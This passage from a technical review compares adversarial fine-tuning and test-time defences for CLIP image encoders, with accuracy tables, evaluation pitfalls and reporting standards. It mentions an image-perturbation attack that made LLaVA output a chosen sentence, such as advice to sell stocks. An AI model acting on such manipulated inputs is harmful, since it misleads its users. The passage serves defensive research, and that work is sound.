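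The fixed list of class texts used to train TeCoA explains much of its accuracy loss on fine-grained classification. FARE trains without the list, and at 2/255 it lost 7.4 points on Cars, compared with 27.8 for TeCoA, 8.6 compared with 27.4 on Flowers, and 5.1 compared with 17.8 on Aircraft. On EuroSAT, FARE's loss was no smaller than TeCoA's.

A second experiment also points to the class list. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* gives results for both methods trained at 4/255 on COCO, a smaller collection of everyday scenes with 80 object categories. On the 11 datasets common to both studies, replacing ImageNet with COCO lowered average clean accuracy from 62.6% to 58.3% for FARE and from 54.6% to 40.4% for TeCoA. A shorter class list should hurt TeCoA more than FARE, which uses no list. The two studies' training settings also differed,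 but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

Another possible explanation for the lost accuracy is that some test images are unlike the training images. FARE preserves embeddings only for images similar to those in its training set, and neither ImageNet nor COCO has many that resemble satellite images. This is consistent with the 10.1% that the FARE encoder trained on COCO scored on EuroSAT, and with the losses on CIFAR-100, which were 14.6 points after training on ImageNet and 31.6 after training on COCO. The Oxford Pets results fit less well. ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds and COCO has no breed categories, yet the loss on Pets was 6.1 points after training on ImageNet and 6.8 after training on COCO.

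The remaining explanation is that robustness itself removes fine detail, as in the example with the third coordinate. That would hurt datasets whose classes differ in small features, such as the shape of a headlight or a petal, and would barely affect datasets of very different objects. This is consistent with the order of the losses on Caltech, STL-10, Cars and Flowers, and with their increase with the training budget, since a stronger attacker can alter more details. But classes that differ in small features also tend to have similar names, so the highest similarity tends to be only slightly above the second highest. Even a displacement that removed no detail would therefore flip more predictions on Cars than on STL-10.

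CIFAR-10 and STL-10 help separate these effects because they share nine of their ten classes, so their prompts are nearly the same. FARE⁴ lost 17.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on STL-10. Class names cannot account for that difference, so it must come from the images. CIFAR-10's images are only 32 pixels wide, while STL-10's are 96 pixels wide and come from ImageNet, so the larger loss on CIFAR-10 could be due to low resolution or unfamiliarity. The cause of the loss on EuroSAT is just as unclear. Training FARE on satellite images would test this directly, because if accuracy stayed low, unfamiliarity could not be the main reason.

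### What a larger training budget buys and costs

Raising FARE's training budget from 2/255 to 4/255 on ViT-L/14 lowered zero-shot clean accuracy by 5.9 points. It raised robust accuracy by 2.8 points at 2/255 and by 11.9 points at 4/255. The same change lowered TeCoA's clean accuracy by 5.8 points but improved its robust accuracy less, with a gain of 4.9 points at 4/255 and a drop of 1.3 points at 2/255.

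The same trade-off appears in the embeddings. Going from FARE² to FARE⁴ raised the mean squared displacement of clean images from 32.7 to 47.6, and lowered that of images attacked at 4/255 from 103.9 to 81.9. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how strong an attack the user expects. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA at 4/255 to make it output a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. The attack succeeded in all 150 attempts against the original encoder, in three against FARE², and in none against FARE⁴. For a user who expects only attacks at 2/255, FARE² gives almost as much robustness as FARE⁴ with half the loss of clean accuracy.

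Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to six budgets in *LORE*. They trained FARE on ViT-B/32 and tested it on the same 13 zero-shot datasets, where the original encoder averages 64.0%.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy loss (points) | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0% | 4.0 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 2/255 | 54.1% | 9.9 | 26.7% | 9.4% |
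| 4/255 | 44.7% | 19.3 | 30.1% | 18.2% |
| 6/255 | 36.0% | 28.0 | 26.5% | 18.7% |
| 8/255 | 31.0% | 33.0 | 23.8% | 18.0% |
| 10/255 | 28.0% | 36.0 | 22.2% | 17.1% |

Raising the perturbation budget beyond 4/255 brought almost no gain in robust accuracy. An encoder that misclassifies a clean image cannot classify the attacked version correctly, so robust accuracy eventually falls along with clean accuracy.

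The decline is probably steeper here than necessary. Schlarmann and colleagues' own ViT-B/32 version of FARE⁴ reached 48.6% clean accuracy and robust accuracies of 33.7% and 21.9%, all higher than in the table. They used smaller batches, which gave them more weight updates per epoch. Khodabandeh and colleagues also observed that clean accuracy collapsed early in training at large budgets, so some of the loss at 8/255 and 10/255 may come from unstable training.

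### Label-free successors

LORE, the method that Khodabandeh and colleagues proposed, adds an explicit limit on how far clean embeddings may move:

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2\le\rho\,\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

During training, a small extra network sets a penalty for each image and raises it when the image exceeds the limit. The team found that this worked better than adding a fixed penalty on clean displacement to the FARE loss. Under this limit, no cosine similarity changes by more than 2√ρ. Most of the ViT-B/32 runs use ρ = 0.1, which allows changes of up to 0.63, so LORE does not guarantee unchanged predictions either.

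In their comparison, LORE⁴ reached 50.2% clean accuracy against 44.7% for FARE⁴, and 35.0% robust accuracy at 2/255 against 30.1%. Most of that gain comes from the weak FARE⁴ baseline, since LORE⁴ improves on Schlarmann and colleagues' own FARE⁴ by 1.6 points clean and 1.3 points robust. LORE's advantage is more convincing at large budgets, where FARE's training becomes unstable. At 10/255, LORE kept 41.2% clean accuracy and FARE 28.0%. LORE did not restore the accuracy lost on EuroSAT, where LORE² scored 23.0% and the original encoder 46.1%.

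Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, removed the frozen original encoder. Their loss raises the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked embeddings of an image, both computed by the encoder being trained. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would minimise this loss, so they treat one of the two embeddings as a constant in each half of the loss to prevent this collapse. The loss does not tie the embeddings to CLIP's text encoder, so the embeddings of a clean image and its attacked copy could both move away from the embedding of the correct prompt. Hossain and Imteaj report better captions than FARE on clean images and somewhat higher robust accuracy on most of their zero-shot datasets. They do not report clean zero-shot accuracy, so their results do not show whether Sim-CLIP reduces the loss of clean accuracy.

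Other groups have kept FARE's loss but reintroduced text. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (DAFT) combines it with a loss that matches attacked images to full captions. When both methods were trained on COCO, DAFT had higher average robust accuracy at 2/255 than FARE (38.9% against 37.7%) but lower clean accuracy (57.4% against 58.3%). *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also brings back labels, training one encoder with TeCoA, another with FARE, and a third that combines them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the FARE objective on larger image encoders and paired them with a text encoder that is robust to changes in wording.

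## PMG-AFT and later regularizers tested on Tiny-ImageNet

TeCoA uses class labels to make an encoder robust but distorts how images relate to other classes. FARE keeps the original embeddings but does not use labels. Several methods try to combine the benefits of both, most by adding a regularizer to the TeCoA loss. This extra term penalises the new encoder for departing from the original CLIP in some respect. PMG-AFT (Pre-trained Model Guided Adversarial Fine-Tuning), which Wang, Zhang and colleagues presented in 2024, set this pattern, and many later methods use nearly the same test procedure.

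### The common test bed

Researchers take CLIP ViT-B/32, freeze its text encoder, and fine-tune the image encoder on Tiny-ImageNet for about ten epochs, usually with two PGD steps per image at a budget of 1/255. This takes little compute. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, trained for three to four hours on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. The researchers then test the encoder on 15 other datasets, which include images of pets, cars, food, textures, satellite views and tissue samples. Most papers report an average over all 16 datasets, although accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet is not zero-shot because the encoder was trained on it.

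The earlier control experiment showed that fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet lowers clean accuracy even without attacks. A regularizer can therefore raise clean accuracy in these tests just by preventing this forgetting, without reducing the accuracy lost to robustness itself.

### The three terms of PMG-AFT

The PMG-AFT loss is

$$L=L_{\text{robust}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\text{ori-adv}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\text{clean}})$$

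Each P is a list of probabilities for the training classes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) = Σ P_k log(P_k/Q_k) measures how far P is from Q. It is zero when the two lists agree, and large when a class has high probability under P but low probability under Q. One training step runs as follows.

1. Run PGD on each image to raise the TeCoA loss.
2. Feed the attacked images through the new encoder to get P_adv, and compute L_robust, which is the TeCoA loss.
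3. Feed the same attacked images through a frozen copy of the original CLIP to get P_ori-adv. The second term pulls P_adv towards it.
4. Feed the unmodified images through the new encoder to get P_clean. The third term pulls P_adv towards it.
5. Add the terms, with α = β = 1, and update the new encoder's weights.

Suppose the original CLIP gives an attacked picture of a cat probabilities of 50% for cat, 40% for dog and 10% for truck. The TeCoA loss alone is lowest at 100% for cat, however the encoder gets there. With the second term added, the total loss is lowest at about 78% for cat, 17% for dog and 4% for truck. Dog remains four times as likely as truck, so training encourages the encoder to keep cats closer to dogs than to trucks.

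The weakness of this term is that the frozen CLIP also receives the attacked image. The two encoders are identical when training starts, so an attack that fools one also fools the other, and the target is wrong. The attacks presumably transfer less well to the frozen CLIP as the new encoder changes. Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting*, avoid this in their version of the term by computing the frozen CLIP's probabilities on unmodified images. They also multiply the term by one minus the probability of the correct class, so that images on which the attack succeeds or nearly succeeds count most.

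The third term, which does not involve the original CLIP, is satisfied by any encoder that gives an image the same probabilities before and after an attack, even if those probabilities are wrong. It should therefore help robustness more than clean accuracy, and it did in ablations where Wang and colleagues added one term at a time. The second term raised clean accuracy from TeCoA's 47.0% to 58.3%, and robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 27.0% to 28.4%. Adding the third raised robust accuracy to 32.0% but lowered clean accuracy to 55.7%.

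With only the second term, clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points, less than the 5.2 points CLIP lost when fine-tuned on unmodified images. The term evidently also prevents forgetting caused by ordinary fine-tuning. A fair non-robust comparison would be CLIP fine-tuned on unmodified images with the same regularizer.

Wang and colleagues also tried matching image embeddings by L2 distance instead of matching class probabilities. This gave 38.3% clean and 22.9% robust accuracy, both lower than TeCoA's without a regularizer. Matching embeddings works better in FARE, which takes its target from the unmodified image. Xing and colleagues, who fine-tuned on web images with captions, likewise found that limiting how far embeddings move helps clean accuracy.

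### Comparison with mixing weights

A much simpler way to recover clean accuracy is to average the weights of the robust encoder with those of the original:

$$\theta_\lambda=\lambda\,\theta_{\text{robust}}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}}$$

Wortsman and colleagues proposed this weight averaging in 2022 for ordinary fine-tuning. *Text Descriptions are Compressive and Invariant Representations for Visual Learning* (2023) explains that fine-tuned weights do better on the training task but worse on unfamiliar data, while the averaged weights do well on both. For a robust encoder, moving λ from 1 to 0 gives a series of models between TeCoA and the original CLIP. A regularizer that only matched one of these models would offer no benefit over averaging, which needs no further training.

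Wang and colleagues plotted PMG-AFT against such an average and found that PMG-AFT had higher clean and robust accuracy. However, their plot has only one point per method, so another value of λ might have come closer.

Another baseline, which requires no new model, is to choose at random between the original CLIP and TeCoA for each image. Clean accuracy would then be a weighted average of the two encoders' accuracies. Robust accuracy would be at least the corresponding average, since a single perturbation would have to fool both encoders to have its full effect. Choosing TeCoA for about a third of the images would match PMG-AFT's 55.7% clean accuracy and guarantee a robust accuracy of about 20.5%. PMG-AFT reached 32.0%, so in this test it was more than a compromise between the two encoders.

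### What later methods preserve

TGA-ZSR, by Yu and colleagues, aims to preserve which parts of an image the encoder matches to the class name. ViT-B/32 divides an image into 49 patches. Multiplying each patch's features by the text embedding of the correct class gives a map of the evidence for that class. Yu and colleagues noticed that attacks shift this map, for instance from an animal's head to the background. They added two terms that pull the new encoder's maps, one of the attacked image and one of the unmodified image, towards the original CLIP's map of the unmodified image.

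In their ablation, the two terms together raised clean accuracy from 45.0% to 56.5% and robust accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 29.5% to 42.0%. They reported 30.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but for a different encoder, trained with a much smaller weight on the term for unmodified images. A follow-up by Yu, Zhang and Xu (2026), *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, refined the map with a second prompt, "This is not a photo of a [class]", meant to pick out the background. The new version, Comp-TGA, gained 2.4 points of robust accuracy under PGD and lost 1.0 point of clean accuracy.

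SAFT, from *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, keeps the TGA-ZSR loss but changes the attack used in training. Perturbations aimed at the prompt "A photo of a {label}" can overfit to that wording. In a test on six animal classes, they lowered every image's similarity to this prompt, but lowered similarity to longer descriptions of the class for only 64.8% of images. SAFT therefore perturbs images to lower their average similarity to five descriptions, written by a language model and filtered for relevance to the class name.

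On the 15 zero-shot datasets, the SAFT version with text-only descriptions scored 3.9 points higher than TGA-ZSR under PGD but only 1.2 points higher under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was 0.7 points higher, which is little more than the variation between training runs. After fine-tuning on full ImageNet, another version of SAFT averaged 63.7% clean accuracy.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, add relations between specific and general classes, such as wolf, canine, mammal and animal, and attack all these levels at once during training. The method represents a general class by combining the embeddings of images from the classes below it in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that can hold a branching tree with little distortion. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet instead of Tiny-ImageNet and reached 62.1% clean accuracy,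 2.8 points below the original CLIP, and 44.3% robust accuracy under PGD. In the same comparison, AoS, a 2025 method that uses many augmented images and texts, reached 61.7% and 43.9%. The hierarchy thus improved only slightly on the best existing method, though combining five hierarchies raised the results to 62.5% and 45.4%.

UCAT, from Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, preserves the strength of the evidence for each class as well as the ranking. Class probabilities depend only on the differences between similarities. An image with similarities of 0.30 to "cat" and 0.25 to "dog" gets the same probabilities as one with 0.20 and 0.15, although the second matches both descriptions less well. UCAT instead computes

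$$a_k=\exp\!\left(\frac{\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k))+1}{0.07}\right)$$

for each class k. In the example, these values are about four times as large for the first image as for the second. The values define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible list of class probabilities is, and becomes more concentrated as the evidence grows. UCAT adds to the TeCoA loss the KL divergence from the attacked image's Dirichlet distribution to the unmodified image's.

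Clean accuracy depended heavily on the choice of divergence. Lu and colleagues reached 54.2% with this term, compared with 43.8% for TeCoA alone. Reversing the order of the two distributions lowered accuracy to 36.7%, and matching ordinary class probabilities instead gave 45.0%.

AGFT, the method of Cui and colleagues, replaces the labels with the original CLIP's class probabilities for the unmodified image, flattened by a factor γ = 0.4. The new encoder is trained to match these probabilities on the attacked image. If it matched them exactly, every difference between two similarities would shrink to 40% of its original size, but the ranking of the classes would stay the same.

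The measurements come close to this. On unmodified images, the original CLIP's highest similarity exceeds its mean similarity by 0.075 on average. For AGFT the difference is 0.029, or 39% of the original's. AGFT also keeps more of the original's likely classes than TeCoA does. When each encoder's five most likely classes are compared with the original's, the classes on both lists average 62% of all the classes on either list for AGFT and 48% for TeCoA.

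### One comparison with shared training data

Results for the same method vary too much between papers to combine. PMG-AFT averages 55.7% clean accuracy over the 16 datasets in its original paper and 46.6% in the TGA-ZSR paper. So the table below uses only results from Lu and colleagues, who fine-tuned CLIP with each method on Tiny-ImageNet, using a perturbation budget of 1/255 and two PGD steps per image. The first three columns are averages over all 16 datasets, and both attacks use the same budget as training. The last column leaves out Tiny-ImageNet.

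| ViT-B/32 encoder | Clean | Robust, 100-step PGD | Robust, AutoAttack | Clean, 15 zero-shot datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 64.9% |
| TeCoA | 43.8% | 29.9% | 28.7% | 42.0% |
| FARE | 53.0% | 12.8% | 2.3% | 53.7% |
| PMG-AFT | 53.7% | 31.6% | 17.9% | 54.1% |
| TGA-ZSR | 49.9% | 31.6% | 30.5% | 48.1% |
| Comp-TGA | 52.1% | 31.4% | 26.2% | 50.6% |
| UCAT | 54.2% | 32.2% | 30.6% | 52.8% |

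UCAT has the best clean average of the robust encoders only because the average includes Tiny-ImageNet. On the 15 zero-shot datasets, PMG-AFT and FARE are slightly ahead of it, and even PMG-AFT loses 10.8 points of clean accuracy. FARE can probably do better than its row shows, since Schlarmann and colleagues' own version, trained with more PGD steps, nearly matched TeCoA's robustness at this budget.

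None of the methods preserves CLIP's accuracy on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. The original CLIP scores 42.7%, and the six robust encoders score between 16.1% and 24.2%. UCAT scores 19.3%, which is lower than PMG-AFT. Lu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's representation of such images is weak to begin with, so the regularizer has little reliable structure to preserve.

### Whether the tradeoff curve moves

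A method improves the tradeoff if it has higher clean accuracy than another at the same robust accuracy, or the reverse. UCAT and TGA-ZSR have almost the same robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but UCAT's clean accuracy is 4.3 points higher. Both beat TeCoA on both measures. Choosing at random between the original CLIP and TeCoA, with the odds set to match UCAT's clean accuracy, would guarantee only 14.6% robust accuracy, less than half of UCAT's. The two regularizers therefore improve the tradeoff rather than just moving along TeCoA's curve.

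The evidence for PMG-AFT is weaker. Under PGD it beats TeCoA on both measures and nearly equals UCAT. Under AutoAttack its robust accuracy is 17.9%, which is 10.9 points below TeCoA's and not far above the 15.2% that a random choice would guarantee at the same clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues also measured 17.9% for PMG-AFT under AutoAttack, but only 10.3% for their TeCoA encoder, so part of the advantage they reported may come from a poorly trained TeCoA.

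Comparing methods at a single setting can mislead, because the baseline might have done better at a different one. Cui and colleagues offer stronger evidence by training AGFT with 20 combinations of γ and the temperature τ. They fine-tuned on ImageNet and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack at 1/255. At nearly the same clean accuracy as PMG-AFT (59.5% against 59.2%), AGFT had 46.2% robust accuracy against 41.7%. Another setting gave 62.0% clean accuracy, 2.8 points more than PMG-AFT, with slightly higher robust accuracy (43.0%). They also varied the baselines' settings, and AGFT stayed ahead over a broad range. At its default setting, AGFT also led PMG-AFT by 2.7 points under AutoAttack.

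AGFT still has a steep tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. Moving from its most robust setting to its most accurate one raised clean accuracy from 60.7% to 63.2% but lowered robust accuracy from 47.1% to 33.3%. Even then, clean accuracy was 3.0 points below the original CLIP's.

Cui and colleagues found larger differences between the methods at larger training budgets. When they trained and tested at 4/255, AGFT kept 49.5% clean accuracy and 21.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 38.2% and 13.2% for TeCoA and 34.6% and 5.2% for PMG-AFT. PMG-AFT may have done worst because it takes its targets from the original CLIP's answers on attacked images, which stronger attacks make even less reliable, whereas AGFT takes its targets from unmodified images. Dong and colleagues, however, found PMG-AFT about level with TeCoA at 4/255, and their own hierarchical method was only 1.1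 points ahead of TeCoA in clean accuracy, compared with 9.5 points at 1/255.

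## How attack strength and dataset choice change the reported results

Lu and colleagues found PMG-AFT slightly more robust than TeCoA under PGD but far less robust under AutoAttack. The encoders and the perturbation budget were the same in both tests, so changing the attack was enough to reverse the ranking. The choice of datasets, the number of test images and how researchers average the results can also change which method seems best.

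### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try them all, so researchers run an attack A and count the images on which it fails. The measured value R_A can therefore be too high but not too low:

$$R(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i:\ \hat{y}(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for all }\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}\ \le\ R_A(\varepsilon)$$

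A weak attack overstates robust accuracy but doesn't affect clean accuracy, which is measured on unperturbed images. This makes a method seem to gain more robustness for the clean accuracy it loses. Suppose a model has 1,000 test images, and for 700 of them some permitted perturbation causes a misclassification. Its true robust accuracy is 30%, but an attack that succeeds on only 500 of those 700 images gives a measured robust accuracy of 50%.

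A weak attack can also overstate the robustness of a defended model far more than that of an undefended one. Schlarmann and colleagues compared an older attack with their own sequence of attacks on OpenFlamingo, a model that writes captions for images. At 2/255, the caption score with the original CLIP encoder was 5.7 under the older attack and 1.3 under the new one. With FARE⁴, the scores were 67.9 and 30.4. The older attack was enough to show that CLIP is vulnerable, but it left FARE⁴ with more than double the score it had under the new one. The new attack was also faster, taking 40 minutes instead of more than five hours.

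### Short PGD and AutoAttack

Most tests on the Tiny-ImageNet encoders use 10 to 100 steps of PGD, with a fixed step size and a single loss. AutoAttack combines four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. It uses several losses and adjusts its step size as it runs. Many groups, including Schlarmann and colleagues, shorten it to save compute, so neither "PGD" nor "AutoAttack" fully specifies which test was run.

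Reported robust accuracy also depends on which version of a loss the attack uses. Schlarmann and colleagues note that Mao and colleagues first tested TeCoA with an untargeted loss, which pushes an image towards any wrong class. AutoAttack's targeted version, which aims at particular wrong classes in turn, is stronger, so the first robust accuracies reported for TeCoA were probably somewhat too high.

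Testing an attack on undefended CLIP gives a rough check of its strength, because undefended CLIP's true robust accuracy is close to zero. For ViT-B/32 at 1/255, the measured values range from 17.4% (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, ten PGD steps) to 0.05% (Xing and colleagues, AutoAttack). *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* reports 2.7%, also with ten PGD steps. The dataset lists differ slightly, but not enough to explain a range this wide. An attack that leaves undefended CLIP with 17% robust accuracy probably also misses many perturbations that would fool the robust encoders. However, the OpenFlamingo result shows that an attack can defeat undefended CLIP and still be too weak to test a robust encoder.

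### Gradient masking and adaptive evaluation

PGD uses gradients to search for harmful perturbations, so a model with uninformative gradients can appear robust even when such perturbations exist. This is called gradient masking.

For example, suppose someone tries to defend CLIP by multiplying its cosine similarities by 10,000 instead of 100. The ranking of the classes stays the same for every image, so the model is exactly as vulnerable as before. But if there are two classes and the correct one leads by 0.05, the wrong one now has a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which the number formats neural networks normally use round to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and measured robust accuracy rises. Attacking with a loss that does not depend on the multiplier would reveal that the model is no more robust.

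Robust accuracy above clean accuracy on the same images is a warning sign of gradient masking or an otherwise inadequate attack, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. Robust accuracy above chance at a budget of 128/255 is also a warning sign, because that budget lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey.

An adaptive evaluation uses an attack designed for the particular defence. The attacker knows every step between the input image and the final answer, including any filtering or random noise, and attacks the whole procedure. For an adversarially fine-tuned encoder, an ordinary attack on the new weights is already mostly adaptive. A defence that modifies the image before classification needs a separate test, because an attack on the encoder alone leaves out the modification.

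### PCAM and scores at chance level

PCAM is a dataset of microscope images of lymph-node tissue, labelled by whether the tissue contains a tumour. The original ViT-L/14 CLIP scores 52.0%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

In the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, FARE⁴ scores 50.0% on unmodified PCAM images and 50.2% under attack at 4/255. A model that gave every image the same label would get these results, since no perturbation could change the label. Robust accuracy is slightly higher because it was measured on a smaller sample of images.

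FARE⁴'s meaningless 50.2% on PCAM counts as much in the average as its score on any other dataset. At 4/255, FARE⁴ leads TeCoA⁴ by 32.4% to 31.9% over the 13 zero-shot datasets. Nearly all of that lead comes from PCAM, where TeCoA⁴ scores 44.0%. Without PCAM, the averages are about 31.0% and 30.9%. FARE⁴'s larger lead at 2/255 is still 3.7 points without PCAM. Excluding PCAM also somewhat reduces the gain from a larger training budget, with FARE⁴'s lead over FARE² at 4/255 falling from 11.9 points to about 10.2.

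PCAM inflates low averages even more. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, TeCoA trained on Tiny-ImageNet at 4/255 has an average robust accuracy of 10.0% over 16 datasets when attacked at the same budget. It scores 44.1% on PCAM, and without that dataset the average is 7.8%. Excluding PCAM also reduces the gain from raising TeCoA's training budget from 1/255 to 4/255, from 3.5 points to 2.2.

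Including PCAM also makes the average loss of clean accuracy look slightly smaller, because a model that starts at 52% can lose only about 2 points before it reaches chance. Without PCAM, FARE⁴'s average loss rises from 12.0 to about 12.6 points. EuroSAT has a similar problem under attack, since FARE⁴'s 11.1% accuracy at 4/255 is barely better than guessing. Researchers can correct for this by rescaling each accuracy a to (a − c)/(1 − c), where c is the chance level. On this scale, 50.2% on PCAM becomes 0.4%.

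### Sampling error

If a model classifies a share p of n randomly chosen images correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 1,000 images and a robust accuracy of 30%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 points either way. The difference between two models tested on separate samples has a standard error of about 2.0 points. Testing both models on the same images reduces this to about 1.0 point if 100 of the 1,000 images are classified correctly by only one of the two models.

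Averaging over datasets reduces the standard error further. For FARE⁴ at 4/255, it is about 0.4 points across 13 datasets, so FARE⁴'s half-point lead over TeCoA⁴ would be weak evidence even if PCAM were a useful test.

Counts of rare events need the same caution. For example, the attacks on LLaVA succeeded three times against FARE² and never against FARE⁴. This difference could be due to chance, because zero successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

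These calculations cover only the variation from the choice of test images. Retraining the encoder or rerunning a random defence adds more. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* tested a defence that combines predictions from flipped and cropped copies of an image. The defence's robust accuracy averaged 33.3% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points.

### Why one combined score misleads

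Averaging clean and robust accuracy favors models that do well on only one of them. The table gives two such averages for results from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, for ViT-B/32 encoders attacked with ten PGD steps at 4/255. The harmonic mean of clean accuracy a and robust accuracy b is 2ab/(a + b), which is low whenever either accuracy is low.

| Encoder | Clean | Robust at 4/255 | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
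|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.5% | 0.1% | 30.8 | 0.2 |
| FARE⁴ | 46.2% | 3.7% | 24.9 | 6.8 |
| PMG-AFT⁴ | 37.6% | 10.7% | 24.1 | 16.7 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 35.6% | 10.0% | 22.8 | 15.6 |

Undefended CLIP ranks first of the four by the ordinary mean of clean and robust accuracy, although it has almost no robustness. It ranks last by the harmonic mean, but FARE⁴ also drops from second to third. Neither formula reflects how often a real user would face an attack or how much harm a mistake would do. Reporting the two accuracies separately avoids an implicit choice about how to weight them.

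### Defences that act only at test time

Test-time defences leave CLIP's weights unchanged and alter each image just before classification. Papers on these defences report much smaller losses of clean accuracy than adversarial fine-tuning causes. If the robust accuracies they report were reliable, most of the loss described so far would be avoidable.

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* introduced test-time counterattacks (TTC), a defence that adds random noise to an image and measures how far its embedding moves. The embeddings of attacked images tend to move unusually little, so TTC treats an image as attacked if the shift is less than 20% of the embedding's length. It then changes the pixels by up to 4/255 to push the embedding away from its current position.

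*Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added random directions and momentum to this search. Its method, DOC, also sets the strength of its intervention by averaging over several noisy copies. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced CSR, which compares an image's embedding with that of a blurred copy. Blurring changes the embedding of an attacked image much more than that of an ordinary one. When the two embeddings differ too much, CSR alters the image to move its embedding towards the blurred copy's.

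The table gives each research team's own results at 4/255, averaged over 16 datasets. The CSR averages combine the results Nie and colleagues give for four groups of datasets.

| Defence | Encoder | Clean, original CLIP | Clean, with defence | Robust, PGD | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | ViT-B/32 | 61.5% | 56.0% | 20.6% | – |
| DOC | ViT-B/32 | 61.5% | 58.3% | 31.0% | 25.9% |
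| CSR | ViT-B/16 | 63.7% | 62.9% | 64.4% | 52.4% |

Clean accuracy doesn't depend on the attack, but averaging it across datasets obscures large losses on some of them. With the settings used here, TTC lowers ImageNet accuracy from 59.7% to 34.0%, and DOC lowers it to 41.9%. A 10.7-point gain on EuroSAT, which random noise alone also produces, raises TTC's average.

TTC also trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy, because it can't detect attacked images perfectly. Raising its detection threshold catches more attacked images but alters more clean ones. At an attack budget of 1/255, a threshold of 10% gives 61.5% clean and 18.1% robust accuracy, the default of 20% gives 59.8% and 39.2%, and 40% gives 47.8% and 44.5%.

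The robust accuracies are much less certain. TTC was tested with PGD and CW, another gradient-based attack, on the assumption that the attacker knew the model's weights but didn't know the user would run a counterattack. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* acknowledges that adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence, have circumvented test-time defences for conventional models. It also acknowledges that an adaptive attack outlined in its supplement may break TTC, but gives no results for it. Jiang and colleagues likewise write that existing test-time defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. They tested DOC with PGD, CW and AutoAttack, but report no attack designed for DOC.

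Nie and colleagues tested CSR against a wider range of attacks, including attacks aimed at a particular wrong class and attacks that ignore class labels. A change to the image's overall colours, which falls outside the usual budget, reduced accuracy from 62.5% to 3.7% because blurring does not remove it.

CSR's robust accuracy under PGD is higher than its clean accuracy. This cannot happen under a worst-case attack on the defended model, because an attacker who knew about the defence could do better by leaving already misclassified images unchanged. Nie and colleagues suggest that CSR exploits information in attacked images about the boundary between classes. The attack uses the correct label to push an image away from its class, so reversing that push may correct even images that CLIP would otherwise have misclassified.

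The results for fine-tuned encoders in the same study are also suspicious. On six datasets of general objects, FARE falls only from 66.6% to 65.4% under AutoAttack at 4/255. In the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, FARE⁴ fell from 61.1% to 32.4% at the same budget. One likely explanation is that Nie and colleagues created the attacked images using undefended CLIP and then tested the other models on them. Schlarmann and colleagues found that images made this way did little harm to systems with robust encoders. If so, the CSR results come from the same kind of attack and are weak evidence of how CSR would perform against an attacker who targets it.

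Independent tests of TTC disagree widely. Nie and colleagues found that its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was below 1% in all four groups of datasets. Jiang and colleagues measured about 22% under an attack with the same name and budget. The two groups used different encoders, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, but that may not fully explain the gap. On ViT-B/32 with ten PGD steps at 1/255, TTC averages 31% in the results from Nie and colleagues, compared with 39% in its original paper.

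These defences have not yet been tested against attacks designed for them, so their robust accuracies are not comparable with those of adversarially trained encoders. Their small losses in clean accuracy are therefore not yet evidence that CLIP can become robust while keeping most of its clean accuracy.

### What a comparable report must state

Readers can compare two robust CLIP models only if both reports give the following details.

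- The perturbation budget in training and in testing, and the image size at which the attacker works. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images at their original size, which gives the attacker only about 2% as many colour values to change as in an image enlarged to 224 × 224.
- The attack's losses and number of steps, and whether it takes every part of the defence into account.
- The number of test images, whether clean and robust accuracy use the same ones, and how much the results vary between runs.
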